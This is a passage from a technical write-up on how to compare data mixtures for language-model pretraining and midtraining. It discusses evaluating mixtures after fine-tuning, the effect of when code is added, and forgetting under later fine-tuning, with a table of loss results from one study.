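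However, as in Olmo 3's scaling analysis, the models differed greatly in size (from 70 million to 14 billion parameters), while a developer comparing mixtures keeps the size fixed. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) also keeps it fixed, comparing 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ in their pretraining data or training objective. Perplexity was a misleading guide to which version would do better after fine-tuning. So the success of loss across model sizes is little reason to trust it for choosing a mixture.

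### Midtraining data judged after fine-tuning

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared midtraining data by the results after fine-tuning. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly C4. Partway through, they began mixing in code, mathematics, FLAN or other text, while a control run continued on C4 alone. They then fine-tuned each model on a target dataset with five random seeds and measured its loss on held-out text from that dataset and from C4. For the largest model:

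| Added in midtraining | Loss on Python after fine-tuning on it | Loss on GSM8K after fine-tuning on it | Loss on C4 after the GSM8K fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Code, 20% | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| FLAN, 5% | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.135 |
| DCLM web pages, 20% | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.137 |

The benefits of code and mathematics lasted through fine-tuning. Mathematics also helped the model retain ordinary web text. FLAN made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the model learns from fine-tuning whatever it would have learned from FLAN. But the comparison favours code, since the model trained on about 23 billion tokens of it and only about 2 billion of FLAN. The researchers also measured only loss, so their results don't show whether FLAN had raised few-shot scores before fine-tuning.

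Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied when code entered the training of two small models and how much of the mixture it took up. When code entered early, after about 12 billion tokens, an 80% share gave the lowest loss on code. When it entered after 105 billion, an 80% share did substantially worse than a 10% share. They write that timing often matters more than the mixture weight, though this result shows that the best weight depends on the timing.

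Increasing the share of code did not make up for adding it later. In one series, code made up 10% of the mixture from 42 billion tokens on, 20% from 63 billion, or 30% from 84 billion. Those settings give about 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code in total, yet the results got worse with each delay. The researchers suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt late in training. The learning rate is another possible cause, because on their cosine schedule it would normally be below a fifth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. A low learning rate could explain why late code helped less, but it less easily explains why an 80% share did worse than a 10% share.

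### When to compare mixtures

Both studies suggest comparing mixtures after giving each candidate model the same short fine-tuning. Microsoft had suggested something similar for Phi-4 after noticing that post-training largely closed the gap to the synthetic-heavy mixtures, and the Olmo 3 team did it for its midtraining runs. Fine-tuning for three passes over 30 million tokens takes far less compute than even a short cooldown test.

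Fine-tuning models on multiple-choice questions before testing them could also make small proxies more useful. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on 64,000 such questions, the models began to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations of pretraining compute, down from about 10²². That is roughly the difference between a model of 410 million parameters and one of 6.9 billion. Developers could then use accuracy to distinguish between mixtures at model sizes where they now have to rely on answer likelihood, although nobody in these studies tested whether this would lead them to the right mixture.

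Because Wang and Heckel's results varied so much with the dataset, the fine-tuning data should resemble what the finished model will receive. There is less evidence for models that will go through reinforcement learning. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a score for base models broadly predicted how they ranked after reinforcement learning on health questions, but it compared only three models.

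The timing results also mean that a developer should test a midtraining source at the point where the final run will introduce it. A test that adds code only at the end may reject a code source, or a proportion of code, that would have worked well if added earlier.

Even a comparison after fine-tuning can come too early if other people will train the model further. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), mixing music text into pretraining hardly changed a model's loss on music after post-training on music. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, models with more music in pretraining forgot less of it. With the total amount of music text fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the loss on music worse right after post-training but better after the chemistry training, so a developer who compared those mixtures right after post-training would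 have chosen the one that led to more forgetting.
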